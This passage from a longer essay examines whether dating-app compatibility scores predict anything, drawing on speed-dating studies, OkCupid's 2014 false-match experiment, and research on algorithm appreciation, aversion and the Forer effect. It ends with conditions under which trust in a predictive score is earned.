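*Enhancing Impression Change Prediction in Speed Dating Simulations Based on Speakers' Personalities* (Matsuo, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) looked at such moments in recordings of 50 Japanese speed dates. Ten participants reviewed their own conversations and marked when their feelings towards the other person changed. Of about 15,200 utterances, 287 improved their feelings and 155 made them worse. Only about 3% of utterances changed how they felt, which gives some support to the idea that a few critical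 moments matter most.

The researchers then trained a language model to predict whether an utterance would improve the listener's feelings. Roughly half the utterances they used did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information in addition to the utterance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| The preceding conversation | 51% |
| Both people's personalities | 61% |
| The preceding conversation and both personalities | 69% |

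Combining the utterance with the personalities worked best, which suggests that the same remark may please one person and not another. A matchmaker can measure personalities in advance but has no utterances until the two people talk, and personalities alone were not significantly better than the utterance alone. The study is too small to be conclusive. With only ten people marking their feelings, the model could have used the personality data to identify who tended to give more positive marks, which would be an actor effect.

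A larger experiment could compare predictions based on information available before and after two people meet. Researchers could interview several thousand single people at length, introduce them in random pairs and record their conversations. One of the strongest current language models would predict relationship effects twice, first from the interviews alone and then with the recordings added. If the interviews were enough for a good prediction, earlier studies had collected too little information. If the model succeeded only with the recordings, that would be another argument for Finkel's short webcam dates.

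## Does being told you are compatible change what happens?

Someone who sees a 90% compatibility score beside a stranger's photograph may write sooner, reply more warmly or forgive a dull first message, even if the score contains no information about the two of them. If this expectation effect is large, a service's score will seem to predict outcomes that it partly caused. The most direct way to measure the effect is to show some users a false score, as OkCupid did in an experiment it disclosed in 2014.

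### OkCupid's false match percentages

In OkCupid's own data, pairs with higher match percentages had longer conversations and exchanged contact details more often, Rudder (2014) reports in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*. But these users had seen the percentage, and Rudder suspected that it might work "just because we tell people it does".

OkCupid told some pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%, and told some good matches that they were bad ones. The full experiment covered true matches of 30%, 60% and 90%, and the site displayed a random percentage that was wrong two thirds of the time (Wade, 2014). Users could still see each other's photographs, profiles and answers. OkCupid counted an exchange as a conversation once it reached four messages.

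CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) reports how likely a first message was to lead to a conversation at the lowest and highest match percentages.

| | Displayed match 30% | Displayed match 90% | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| True match 30% | 10% | 17% | +7 points |
| True match 90% | 16% | 20% | +4 points |
| Effect of the true match | +6 points | +3 points | |

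On average, displaying 90% instead of 30% added 5.5 percentage points, and a true match of 90% instead of 30% added 4.5 points. The score was therefore not a pure placebo, but displaying a higher one also made a difference. Rudder was comparing the 17% with the 16% when he wrote that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". He also noted that pairs did best when they were a good match and knew it.

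The averages suggest that slightly more than half of the difference between the 10% and 20% conversation rates comes from the displayed score. Rudder similarly told NPR that the match percentage is "kind of half the story" and the label is the other half. Outside the experiment, OkCupid showed users their true percentage, so its ordinary records would contain only those two rates, and anyone studying them would conclude that a high score doubles the chance of a conversation.

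The displayed score had a smaller effect on whether anyone sent a first message than on whether a conversation followed. Among pairs with a true match of 30%, *OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016) gives the chance of a first message as 14.2% when the site displayed 30% and 16.9% when it displayed 90%. Multiplying these figures by the share of first messages that led to conversations gives about 14 conversations per 1,000 pairs with the true score and 29 with the false one. Most of that increase comes from more first messages leading to conversations.

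### How much the experiment proves

Rudder's post doesn't give the number of pairs who took part. In WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, he later mentioned about 500 people who had sent messages, and on NPR he mentioned "a thousand users or whatever it was". If 500 first messages were spread evenly over the four cells of the table, the average display effect of 5.5 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000, the margin would be about 4.5 points, which would make the display effect statistically significant and the effect of the true match borderline. Pairs with a true or displayed match of 60% would leave even fewer messages for these four cells.

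The effect of the true match score is harder to interpret than that of the displayed score, because OkCupid could randomise only the displayed one. Its formula subtracts more from the score when a pair has fewer shared questions, so a pair needs at least ten to reach 90%. People who answer many questions may also use the site more and reply more often. Unless OkCupid allowed for this, part of the 4.5 points could come from how active the users were rather than how well they suited each other.

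Users could have discovered a false score by checking the profile and answers, but many probably didn't look closely. A user who doesn't read a profile has little reason to doubt the percentage displayed on it. In another experiment, OkCupid hid the text of some profiles and found that the photograph accounted for nearly all of how users rated a person, and the text for less than 10%.

Exchanging four messages is also only an early step toward a relationship. Rudder wrote that a higher displayed score seemed to increase exchanges of contact details too, but he called those data noisier and gave no figures. He did not report whether the pairs met or liked each other in person. One user commented under his post that she had spent two hours at a time with dates who bored her, hoping things would improve because the site had rated them above 90%. Her experience suggests that a high score can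 lead someone to give a date more time without finding them any more appealing.

The lack of consent attracted more criticism than the statistics did. Rudder told WNYC Studios that people behave differently when they know what a study is about, and that the worst possible outcome was "a stale conversation". The interviewers suggested a worse outcome, in which a false 90% match score leads someone to overlook a disagreement about whether anyone is ever obligated to have sex, a question OkCupid asks its users. The company told users the correct percentage afterwards, and Rudder said in Illinois Humanities' *Why dating site OKCupid performed secret experiments on its users* (2015) that nobody in the deliberately bad matches had complained.

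### Belief in the algorithm and first dates

For *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating* (2021), Liesel Sharabi, a communication researcher at Arizona State University, surveyed online daters before and after a first date. Those who had more faith in compatibility matching reported better dates. Sharabi concluded that participants' belief in the algorithms mattered more than whether the algorithms worked.

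Sharabi calls this a placebo effect in *Finding Love on a First Data*, a later article about matching algorithms. That is a stronger claim than a survey can support, because nobody assigned the participants their beliefs. Cheerful people may be more likely both to trust an algorithm and to enjoy a date, whoever they are with. That would be an actor effect in the social relations model. People who have already met someone they liked through an app may also trust it more, and they may be better at dating or more attractive to others.

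Asking about beliefs before the date rules out the possibility that a good evening made people think better of the algorithm, but not that something else caused both the belief and the good evening. Trust may also come from how people use an app. *Dating algorithms*, a two-wave survey with 521 young app users in its second wave, starts from the theory that excessive swiping, driven by a fear of missing out, leads to trust in algorithms.

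Comparing belief with accuracy is also difficult because, if none of the algorithms can predict who will enjoy a date, differences in their accuracy will be too small to matter, and almost any belief linked to enjoyment will seem more important. An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly giving some daters a high score and others a low one before they meet, then asking both people about the date. OkCupid could have run such an experiment, but it reported only on messages.

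Sharabi's explanation is still plausible. In ASU News' *How dating app algorithms are changing the way people meet* (2026), she suggests that people who believe they are highly compatible may approach each other more positively, which can affect how the connection develops. A high score may also imply that the other person is likely to be interested. One of the WNYC Studios interviewers recalled research by the psychologist Arthur Aron in which people were much more likely to fall for a stranger if they were told that the stranger was attracted to them, whether or not it was true.

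### Compatibility badges and familiar faces

Online experiments with fictitious dating candidates have found weaker effects of displayed scores. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, invented an algorithm and, to make it credible, gave every participant a sham personality test and the same vaguely worded report, supposedly based on their answers. In their first experiment, which was about voting, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.7 out of 9 on average.

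Two of the four experiments were about dating. Participants looked at 40 photographs for a second each, then rated how willing they would be to message eight people, on a scale from 1 to 9. To influence the ratings, the researchers showed one group a badge saying "+90% compatibility" on four of the eight photographs. Another group saw no badges, but four of the eight faces had already appeared five times each among the 40 photographs, which made them familiar. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher participants rated those four people than the other four.

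| | Participants in the two groups | Compatibility badge | Familiar face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dating experiment | 184 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.24 (significant) |
| Second dating experiment | 198 | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.41 (significant) |

The badge had clearly increased willingness to vote for fictitious politicians, so Agudo and Matute expected it to work in the first dating experiment too, but it failed their test twice. They suggest that people may accept an algorithm's explicit advice on matters that seem objective, such as politics, but resist it on matters of personal taste.

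The badge may have had an effect even though its results were not statistically significant. In the first dating experiment, its estimated effect was as large as that of familiarity, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The reported p-values for the badge, 0.083 and 0.097, seem to include a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Without it, the same test statistics would correspond to about 0.008 and 0.005. A small effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations is therefore more likely than none, but these experiments don't support the idea that a compatibility percentage strongly influences people.

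OkCupid's data on first messages are not very different from Agudo and Matute's results, since the increase from 14.2% to 16.9% is only about 0.1 standard deviations. Agudo and Matute's experiments couldn't test for the larger increase in conversations, because the people in the photographs couldn't reply. Their participants also had nothing at stake and had not spent months on a site where they learned to look for high percentages.

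The result for familiar faces matters for apps that don't display scores. If a hidden ranking repeatedly shows a user the same profile, the repetition alone might make the person pictured more appealing. The user would have no score to question and might not notice the influence.

### Choosing one person out of four

*Online dating system design and relational decision making* (Tong, Hancock and Slatcher, 2016) studied how a dating site's design affects its users' decisions. Students wrote a dating profile, described what they wanted in a partner and returned to the laboratory a week later to see their supposed matches, whose profiles were all fake.

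In the first experiment, 19 students chose from four profiles and 24 received a single profile that an algorithm called START had supposedly found for them. Those who chose for themselves felt more in control (4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.4). The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the decision or how much they wanted to pursue the person. With only 43 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

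In the second experiment, all 83 students received four profiles. The experimenters told 35 of them that START had picked all four and had identified one as the "most optimal match". No algorithm had been involved, and the supposed best match was the same profile for all 35. Nineteen of them (54%) chose it, compared with about nine expected by chance.

That profile could have been slightly more attractive than the others, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because choices were spread fairly evenly among the 48 students who received no recommendation. The paper's test statistic implies that no more than 17 of them (35%) chose any one profile. Some students may also have followed the recommendation to be cooperative, since an experimenter gave it to them in person.

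The recommendation changed whom the students chose, but it had no direct effect on how much they wanted to pursue that person. Tong and colleagues found an indirect link, in which students with the recommendation felt more in control, feeling in control was associated with satisfaction, and satisfaction was associated with interest in a relationship. But the experimenters randomised only the recommendation, so students may have felt satisfied with their decision because they liked the profile they chose.

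Forced choices may exaggerate a score's importance. A student who likes two profiles equally can use the recommendation to break the tie, even if it barely changes their opinion of either person. Agudo and Matute's participants rated each photograph separately, so they had no ties to break. Users of real apps make both kinds of decision, because they can like as many people as they want but have time to meet only a few.

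### How a random score can appear accurate

Suppose a service tosses a coin for each of 2,000 pairs and gives the pair a score of 90% for heads or 30% for tails. One person in each pair sends a first message. Without a displayed score, 10% of these messages would lead to a conversation. Displaying a score of 90% raises this to 17%, as it did for OkCupid's bad matches.

| Score from the coin toss | Pairs | Conversations if the score is hidden | Conversations if the score is displayed |
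|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 170 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The AUC is 0.5 when the score is hidden, the same as guessing. When the score is displayed, the AUC rises to about 0.57, and high-scoring pairs are 70% more likely to have a conversation. The difference is much too large to be due to chance. An analyst who didn't know about the coin could honestly report that the score predicts conversations.

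An out-of-sample test wouldn't reveal the problem, because new users who saw the coin-toss scores would respond to them in the same way. The scores would pass validation every time without providing any evidence of compatibility.

A service that trains its model on users' behaviour could build the error into the next version. If it showed high scores to people with compatible star signs, those pairs would have more conversations. Star signs would then predict success in the new training data, and the service would keep recommending people on that basis.

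To separate a score's predictive power from the effect of seeing it, a service can hide the score from a random group of users and check whether it still predicts what they do. It can also display random scores, as OkCupid did, and compare well-matched and badly matched pairs who saw the same number. Making this comparison within each column of OkCupid's table removes the expectation effect and leaves differences of 6 and 3 points.

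Students in the speed-dating studies never saw a score, so those studies tested only the traits, which failed to predict relationship effects. eHarmony's married couples, however, knew that the company had matched them, and some may have rated their marriages more generously for that reason. The placebo group that Finkel and colleagues proposed would show how much of the satisfaction came from believing in the match.

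### Could the effect last into a relationship?

None of these experiments followed couples beyond the first messages or choices, so any lasting effect of showing people a score has to be inferred from what is known about each stage. A false 90% could have a lasting effect by prompting two people to write to each other, since they may go on to meet and form a real relationship. This is especially plausible if Eastwick and his coauthors are right that compatibility comes mainly from the history a couple creates together.

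Expectations can also affect how people behave. Outside dating, Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who learned of an algorithm's badly wrong prediction about them shifted their behaviour towards it. One explanation they offer is anchoring, in which people use the score as a starting point for judging what others expect. Someone who sees a 30% compatibility score might similarly make less effort on a date because it seems unlikely to go well, which would make the date duller for the other person.

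A compatibility score influences people most when they know little else about each other. After several hours together, both have much better evidence than a percentage. Tong and colleagues suggest that high expectations may make the first meeting more disappointing, since people may have idealised someone who turns out to be ordinary. If so, displaying a score could increase replies but reduce attraction when people meet. A service that counted only conversations would miss the drop in attraction.

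OkCupid could have learned more by comparing the same pairs months later, but correcting the scores would have complicated the comparison. Some users may have lost interest when they learned that their 90% match was really 30%, while others may have liked the person enough by then not to care. Rudder didn't say which reaction was more common.

### Would a helpful illusion be a benefit?

A high score could be useful even if it predicts nothing, provided it encourages people who are shy or impatient to give each other a chance. Most introductions fail, some probably because neither person made much effort. Seven more conversations for every 100 first messages would help users who wanted to talk to someone.

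Users who already have more matches than they can answer would gain less from being told they are compatible with someone, because they would mostly be moving their attention from one person to another. If the score contains no information, this shift neither helps nor harms them on average. If the score is partly accurate, falsely raising it for bad matches takes time away from better ones.

Low scores have a downside too. OkCupid's good matches had fewer conversations when the site displayed a 30% match, and a service with inaccurate scores will routinely discourage some promising pairs in the same way. Giving everyone 90% wouldn't solve this, because users would soon stop treating the number as special. Too much confidence in a high score could also keep someone in an unhappy relationship or make them slower to notice that a date is unsafe.

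A service might get some of the benefit of a compatibility score honestly by telling users that first impressions are unreliable and encouraging them to give each date a fair chance, without claiming to know how well the two people suit each other. The service could easily test whether this works as well as a score by randomly showing some users the advice, some the score and some neither, then asking everyone after the date whether they wanted to meet again.

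## Why do people trust unvalidated scores, and when is trust earned?

A displayed score can influence only people who give it some weight. South China Morning Post describes an event at which the AI dating app Known gave its users champagne, caviar and an envelope naming the person its AI had chosen for them. A guest who took an interest in that person only because the AI had picked them would be deferring to it, which means trusting a judgment because of its source, without checking the reasons for it. Deference is often sensible, as with weather forecasts, which have a long track record. Compatibility scores have very little of one, so trust in them must come from somewhere else.

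### What people say about dating algorithms

Most Americans do not say they believe in algorithmic matchmaking. Pew Research Center's *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field* (2023) reports that 21% of adults thought algorithms like those on dating apps could determine whether two people could fall in love, 35% thought they could not, and 43% were unsure.

People oppose AI more clearly when asked whether it should judge romantic compatibility at all. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About two-thirds wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, while 74% wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (Axios, 2025) puts the two-thirds figure at 66%, higher than the 60% who opposed a role for AI in decisions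 about governing the country.

People who use dating apps can sound much more confident. Nader and Lee (2022), in *Folk Theories and User Strategies on Dating Apps*, surveyed 298 Tinder users, and 79.5% believed Tinder could infer from their activity on the app who attracted them. The two results are compatible because learning one person's taste from thousands of swipes is easier than predicting whether two people will fall in love, and because people who distrust dating algorithms are probably less likely to use Tinder.

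The latest surveys come from dating companies, which have an interest in the answers. Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* covers about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39, surveyed in April and May 2026. Nearly half (47%) had a negative view of AI in romantic contexts, although 64% could see it helping them date, mostly by improving a profile or keeping a conversation going, for example. 60% turned to friends for deeper personal advice, and 20% turned to AI. The dating app Aisle surveyed 8,240 urban singles in India. According to FHM India's *Half of India's singles now let AI check their dating texts* (2026), 51.2% ran their messages through AI before sending them, but 64.2% trusted their own instincts over the chatbot.

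Surveys like these are a poor guide to how much people defer to algorithms. Someone can tell a pollster that AI should have no say in love and still browse profiles in the order an algorithm chose. Using an app does not prove trust in its ranking either. In Nader and Lee's survey, 86.2% said they would prefer an app that let them filter the profiles themselves. To measure deference directly, researchers have to give people advice and see whether they change their minds.

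### When people follow an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did this by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and letting them revise the estimate. They then calculated how far each person had moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after seeing advice of 163 pounds. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, and those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 in the first group and 149 in the second. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

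In another experiment, about matchmaking, 286 participants predicted how a person called Mike or Julia would rate a potential partner, then saw an estimate that came either from "an algorithm" or from 48 other people. They again gave more weight to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues described this experiment to other researchers, who predicted the opposite result.

Participants in these experiments were right to follow the algorithm more closely. It makes sense to count advice from one stranger equally with your own guess if the two of you are about as accurate, and to count the average of hundreds of guesses more heavily. The advice of 163 pounds was one pound below the true weight. In a later experiment, national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. But participants in the weight-guessing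 task had no evidence that the advice was good, and they might have followed bad advice just as readily if it had carried the same label.

Other psychologists have emphasised the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen any errors usually preferred the algorithm, so the experiments do not show that people dislike algorithms in general.

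Trust also depends on the subject of the advice. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, which Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes as a field experiment, four Facebook advertisements offered financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm.

| Advice offered | Clicked on the human adviser | Clicked on the algorithm |
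|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Dating | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Facebook's software helps decide who sees an advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed, but a fourfold gap for dating is still large. Castelo and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that people trust algorithms with tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts and prefer humans for tasks that seem to require intuition.

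The matchmaking experiment seems to contradict this, but its participants were predicting someone else's attraction. They knew little about Mike or Julia, so the advice was valuable to them. People looking for their own partner feel they know their own taste better than anyone else does. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

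Research on newer AI gives little support to the idea that people are generally averse to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied whether they were told a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. However, economic questions are very different from romantic compatibility, and an answer is easier to judge than a match because a reader can see whether its argument makes sense.

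### How a baseless verdict can seem accurate

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published a classroom demonstration of how easily people accept a description of themselves. He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a report that each student believed was individual. All the reports were identical. Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book, and they described common experiences such as wanting approval and being self-critical. On average, the students rated the report's accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

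People often accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Agudo and Matute used it to make their made-up algorithm credible. A matchmaker can easily produce the same effect with a written explanation. "You both value honesty, and you enjoy adventure as well as quiet evenings at home" would fit most couples, but a couple who reads it about themselves may take it as evidence that the service understands them. A service could check for this by giving some users an explanation written for a different pair and asking all users how well theirs fits.

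A number can make a compatibility judgment seem more objective. Participants considered algorithmic recommendations of romantic partners more reliable when Castelo and colleagues described the task as one that benefits from quantitative analysis. The experiment changed how participants saw the task, not how exact the number was, so it does not show that people trust "94%" more than "good match". Participants also responded weakly to Agudo and Matute's "+90% compatibility" badge, which suggests that a number alone has limited influence in dating.

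Castelo and colleagues report that people are less likely to accept that an algorithm outperforms humans at subjective tasks, even when they see proof. A dating company might therefore gain more trust by describing love as a problem for data analysis than by testing its score. It could describe love this way before making any matches.

Making the algorithm seem more human has a similar effect. In another of their experiments, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Reliance was 0.22 when the researchers described the task as a matter of feelings and intuition, compared with 0.41 when they described it as a matter of objective indicators. The gap nearly disappeared (0.36 and 0.40) among participants who had first read about algorithms that create art and music and understand emotions. An AI matchmaker that interviews users in a warm voice may gain trust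 in the same way, whether or not it is better at choosing partners.

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would believe predictions that had no basis. The 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game. They then received three predictions about their future as investors, supposedly from astrology, their personality profile and an AI model. The researchers had written all the predictions in advance. Half the participants were told that they were rational and would do better than average, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse.

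The table shows how valid the predictions seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's estimates for women with a bachelor's degree.

| Supposed source | Flattering prediction | Unflattering prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.10 | 3.91 |
| Personality profile | 5.17 | 3.98 |
| Astrology | 4.44 | 3.25 |

In an experiment on predictions about people's future investment behaviour, participants found predictions supposedly made by AI more convincing than those attributed to astrology, but no more convincing than those attributed to a personality test. Good news mattered more than the source, since participants rated unflattering predictions below the midpoint of 4 whatever their supposed source. People who were more interested in their future investment behaviour also found the predictions more valid. A high compatibility score is also good news about something single people care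 about.

Participants trusted the source less than the prediction. They thought the flattering AI prediction was true of them, but rated the reliability of its source at about 4.2, which is close to neutral and 0.91 points below the prediction's perceived validity. People who scored higher on analytical thinking did not find the predictions significantly less valid.

Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI one, and they describe belief in AI as a kind of "rational superstition". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all three predictions made the same claim in almost the same words, apart from their openings. Someone who already considered herself a rational investor would have found that claim convincing from any source, without being superstitious about AI. Stronger evidence of a link to superstition is that people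 with more paranormal beliefs rated the AI prediction as more valid. The difference between people with the lowest and highest scores for such beliefs would be roughly 1.6 points.

### Why dating rarely corrects a bad score

People can lose misplaced trust in predictions if they find out when those predictions are wrong. If a weather forecaster promises a dry day and it rains, people can see the mistake. But a dull date after a compatibility score of 92% is only weak evidence against the score, because even an accurate scoring system would often give high scores to pairs who then had a dull date.

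One person also goes on too few dates to test a score. Suppose a useful score would raise the chance that a date leads to a relationship from 5% to 10%. A user who goes on ten high-scoring dates has a 35% chance of no relationship if the score works, and a 60% chance if it is worthless. Ten failures therefore raise the odds that the score is worthless rather than useful by a factor of only about 1.7. Ten dates may take a year, and a reasonable person could still be undecided afterward.

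Success can be just as misleading, because a user who meets a partner on the second date will probably delete the app, feel grateful to it and never learn how a random introduction would have gone. In Pew Research Center's 2023 survey, 30% of online daters with positive experiences thought algorithms could predict love, compared with 18% of those with negative experiences. People may be judging algorithms by their own luck, but those who already believed in algorithms may also have enjoyed their dates more.

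Users can find out that some of a score's recommendations were bad, but they almost never find out which of the people it rejected would have been good partners.

When things go wrong, users can usually find several explanations other than a faulty algorithm. Nader and Lee studied Reddit posts in which Tinder users shared folk theories, or informal ideas, about how the algorithm works. Some thought the app punished people for being too choosy, others for liking too many profiles. These theories imply opposite remedies, but both persist because nobody outside Tinder can properly test either. A user who gets few matches can therefore always blame the way they swipe.

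Others blame themselves. One Reddit user described spending many nights feeling worthless because of the algorithm. Nader and Lee suggest that folk theories can protect users from this by giving them something other than their own worth to blame. That is a benefit, but a theory about how to get better matches from the algorithm still assumes that it could find the right person if used correctly.

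Hu and Rui argue in *The relationship between preference for online social interaction and affective well-being* that people who believe an app can find compatible partners may interpret bad experiences on it more positively. If so, the people who trust an algorithm most will learn the least from its failures. Their survey of 361 Chinese users does not establish this, because it did not follow how anyone's beliefs changed after a bad date.

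Algorithm aversion does not protect daters from trusting unvalidated scores. In Dietvorst's experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm after they saw its forecast next to the correct answer, but daters almost never get a correct answer to compare with a score. Castelo and colleagues also find that people rely more on algorithms they have used before, so daters can come to trust an app just because it is familiar.

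Users' attempts to manage the algorithm can also distort the data it learns from. In Nader and Lee's survey, 22.5% said they had liked profiles that did not interest them, and 12.1% said they had rejected profiles that did. Many of the first group wanted more matches. A system that treats every like as a sign of attraction will infer preferences these users do not have.

### What would earn deference

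Nobody can check the grounds for every piece of advice, so people have to take some of it on trust. It is reasonable to trust a score when it has a record of predicting the outcome it is meant to predict, it does better than a simple alternative, its error rates are known, and someone is answerable when it fails. Forecasts of the chance of rain meet all four conditions.

If it rains on 30 of 100 days, the simple alternative of forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day has a mean squared error of 0.21. A better forecaster gives a 60% chance on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and a 10% chance on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. This lowers the mean squared error to 0.15, so the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 29%. The forecasts are also calibrated, meaning that the percentages match how often it rains, which is on 60% of the "60%" days and 10% of the "10%" days.

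| Condition | Chance of rain | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|
| A record on the stated outcome | Forecasters can check every forecast within days | Some evidence for likes and conversations, and very little for attraction in person, satisfaction or staying together |
| Better than a simple alternative | Forecasters compare their results with the usual weather for the season | eharmony and OkCupid have not published a comparison with popularity, age and distance |
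| Known error rates | A well-calibrated 60% comes true about 60 times in 100 | OkCupid once published conversation rates for a few scores; eharmony does not link its scores to any frequency |
| Someone answerable | A public weather service has to explain a missed storm | Regulators can stop a company from exaggerating, but its users cannot demand its results |

Whether a score meets the first condition depends on the outcome it is used to predict. An app whose algorithm produced more mutual likes in a field experiment, like the one Rios and colleagues tested, has earned some trust for producing mutual likes but none for predicting who will be happy together.

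A score can earn people's trust even if they don't understand how it works. Few people understand the physics in a weather model, but they can see how often its forecasts are right. OkCupid published its formula, which helps outsiders find mistakes and test it, but only a test can show whether couples with high percentages do well.

These conditions are stricter than the ones people apply to a friend who says "you two would get on", but a company that claims to have measured compatibility is asking for more trust, so it should have better evidence. Most people treat the friend's suggestion as a hunch. The friend has no published error rate, but usually knows both people, can answer questions about them, and may have to face them afterwards if the evening goes badly.

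Another objection is that love is too complicated to forecast like rain. This may well be true, but it counts against the scores. If nobody can say in advance how often a score will be right, users have no reason to trust it over their own impression of a person.

### Is a score a harmless way to start?

The best defence of compatibility scores, which doesn't depend on their accuracy, is that they give a user with 500 profiles to choose from a place to start. The user can then meet the person and decide for themselves. Sharabi takes a similar view in ASU News, where she calls it "a myth" that dating algorithms know the secret to compatibility but describes them as tools that shape whom people encounter.

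This defence works for many users. Suppose one candidate in 20 would suit a particular user, and a score that contains no information removes half of all candidates. In a city with 1,000 candidates, about 25 of the 50 suitable ones remain, which is more than most people have time to date. Picking from the remaining 500 is no worse for the user than picking at random from all 1,000. But in a small town with 20 candidates, only one would suit the user, and there is a 50% chance that the score removes that person.

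People with unusual tastes are in much the same position as people in small towns. Some Reddit users in Nader and Lee's study, including one attracted to gender-nonconforming women, worried that Tinder could not learn what they were looking for. Others complained that it recommended only conventionally attractive people. A score that mostly reflects general popularity will serve these users worst, and missing a good match hurts them most.

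Known charges $15 for a meeting, which may be a fair price for an introduction to someone who also wants to meet. Paying it for compatibility makes sense only if Known's matches turn out better than random ones within the user's own limits on age, distance and plans for children. A company that openly sold random introductions might find it hard to charge as much.

Users also give matching services personal information about their past relationships, upbringing, beliefs and sexual attitudes, and an AI interview can draw out details that they might not put on a form. If the answers do not improve the match, users risk a leak or misuse for no benefit. A service could remove each question in turn, check whether its predictions for new pairs get worse, and stop asking the questions that make no difference.

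The defence fails completely when people use a verdict to end a relationship. Someone unhappy with a partner can describe the situation to a chatbot and ask whether they are compatible. The chatbot gets only one side, and even with questionnaires from both partners, Joel and colleagues could hardly predict how a couple's satisfaction would change. The person asking also has far more information about the relationship than the chatbot. Talking it through may still help them think, and a chatbot might point out signs of abuse that they have learned to overlook, but a verdict on compatibility adds nothing they should act on.

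How much weight to give a score depends on the consequences of being wrong. Using an unvalidated score to decide which of two appealing strangers to message first is reasonable. But it isn't a good enough reason to reject someone who seems appealing, or to stay with or leave a partner. Users can test how much a score is influencing them by imagining that the app had picked the person at random. If they would still want to go on the date, the score is doing no harm.

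### How far the lesson carries

Matchmaking is one of many areas in which people use software to predict what will happen to someone. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend if released before trial, and base a decision on that prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important systems as case studies. They concluded that the same objections applied to all eight, that redesigning the systems would not easily resolve those objections, and that developers should have to show that their systems are not harmful.

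Most of their objections also apply to compatibility scores.

| Objection | Example from matchmaking |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A low score comes true because it discouraged both people |
| The measured outcome differs from what matters | An app counts mutual likes, but its users want a relationship |
| The people in the data differ from those being judged | eHarmony took its weights from married couples and applied them to strangers |
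| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Questionnaires predicted almost none of the relationship effects in speed-dating |
| The system works worse for some groups | Popular profiles crowd out those that suit unusual tastes |
| Appeals are costly | Users cannot ask anyone to reconsider a hidden ranking |
| People adapt their behaviour to the system | Tinder users like profiles that do not interest them |

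The problem of missing feedback applies especially well to hiring, and Ye and colleagues have proposed using CogniPair for job interviews as well as dates. An employer who hires only applicants with high scores may be pleased with them, but will never see how the rejected applicants would have performed. If most applicants could do the job, even a worthless score would appear to work. Similarly, a lender who refuses everyone with a low credit score never learns which of them would have repaid.

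Other predictions about people may still work even though predictions of compatibility have failed. Compatibility depends on two people together, while a borrower's risk of missing payments concerns only one. In the speed-dating studies, individual popularity was also partly predictable. Lenders have millions of completed loans, each with a due date and a clear result. A credit score may therefore meet the first three conditions for deference, and criticism of it has to be based on its own record.

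People also have less power over scores used in courts and hiring than over dating scores. Someone who dislikes a match percentage can ignore it or leave the app, but a defendant cannot leave the court, and a job applicant may never learn that a score ruled them out. Court and hiring scores therefore need stronger evidence than dating scores do, and a proper way to appeal. Hidden rankings on dating apps fall in between, because users can leave but cannot see whom the app has kept from them.

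Even an accurate forecast may not justify the decision an institution bases on it. Suppose a system correctly identifies defendants who are likely to miss their court date. Some will miss it because they forget or have no transport, and a text message or a bus ticket would help them more cheaply and fairly than jail. The forecast doesn't identify these causes, so the court still has to work them out and decide how to respond.
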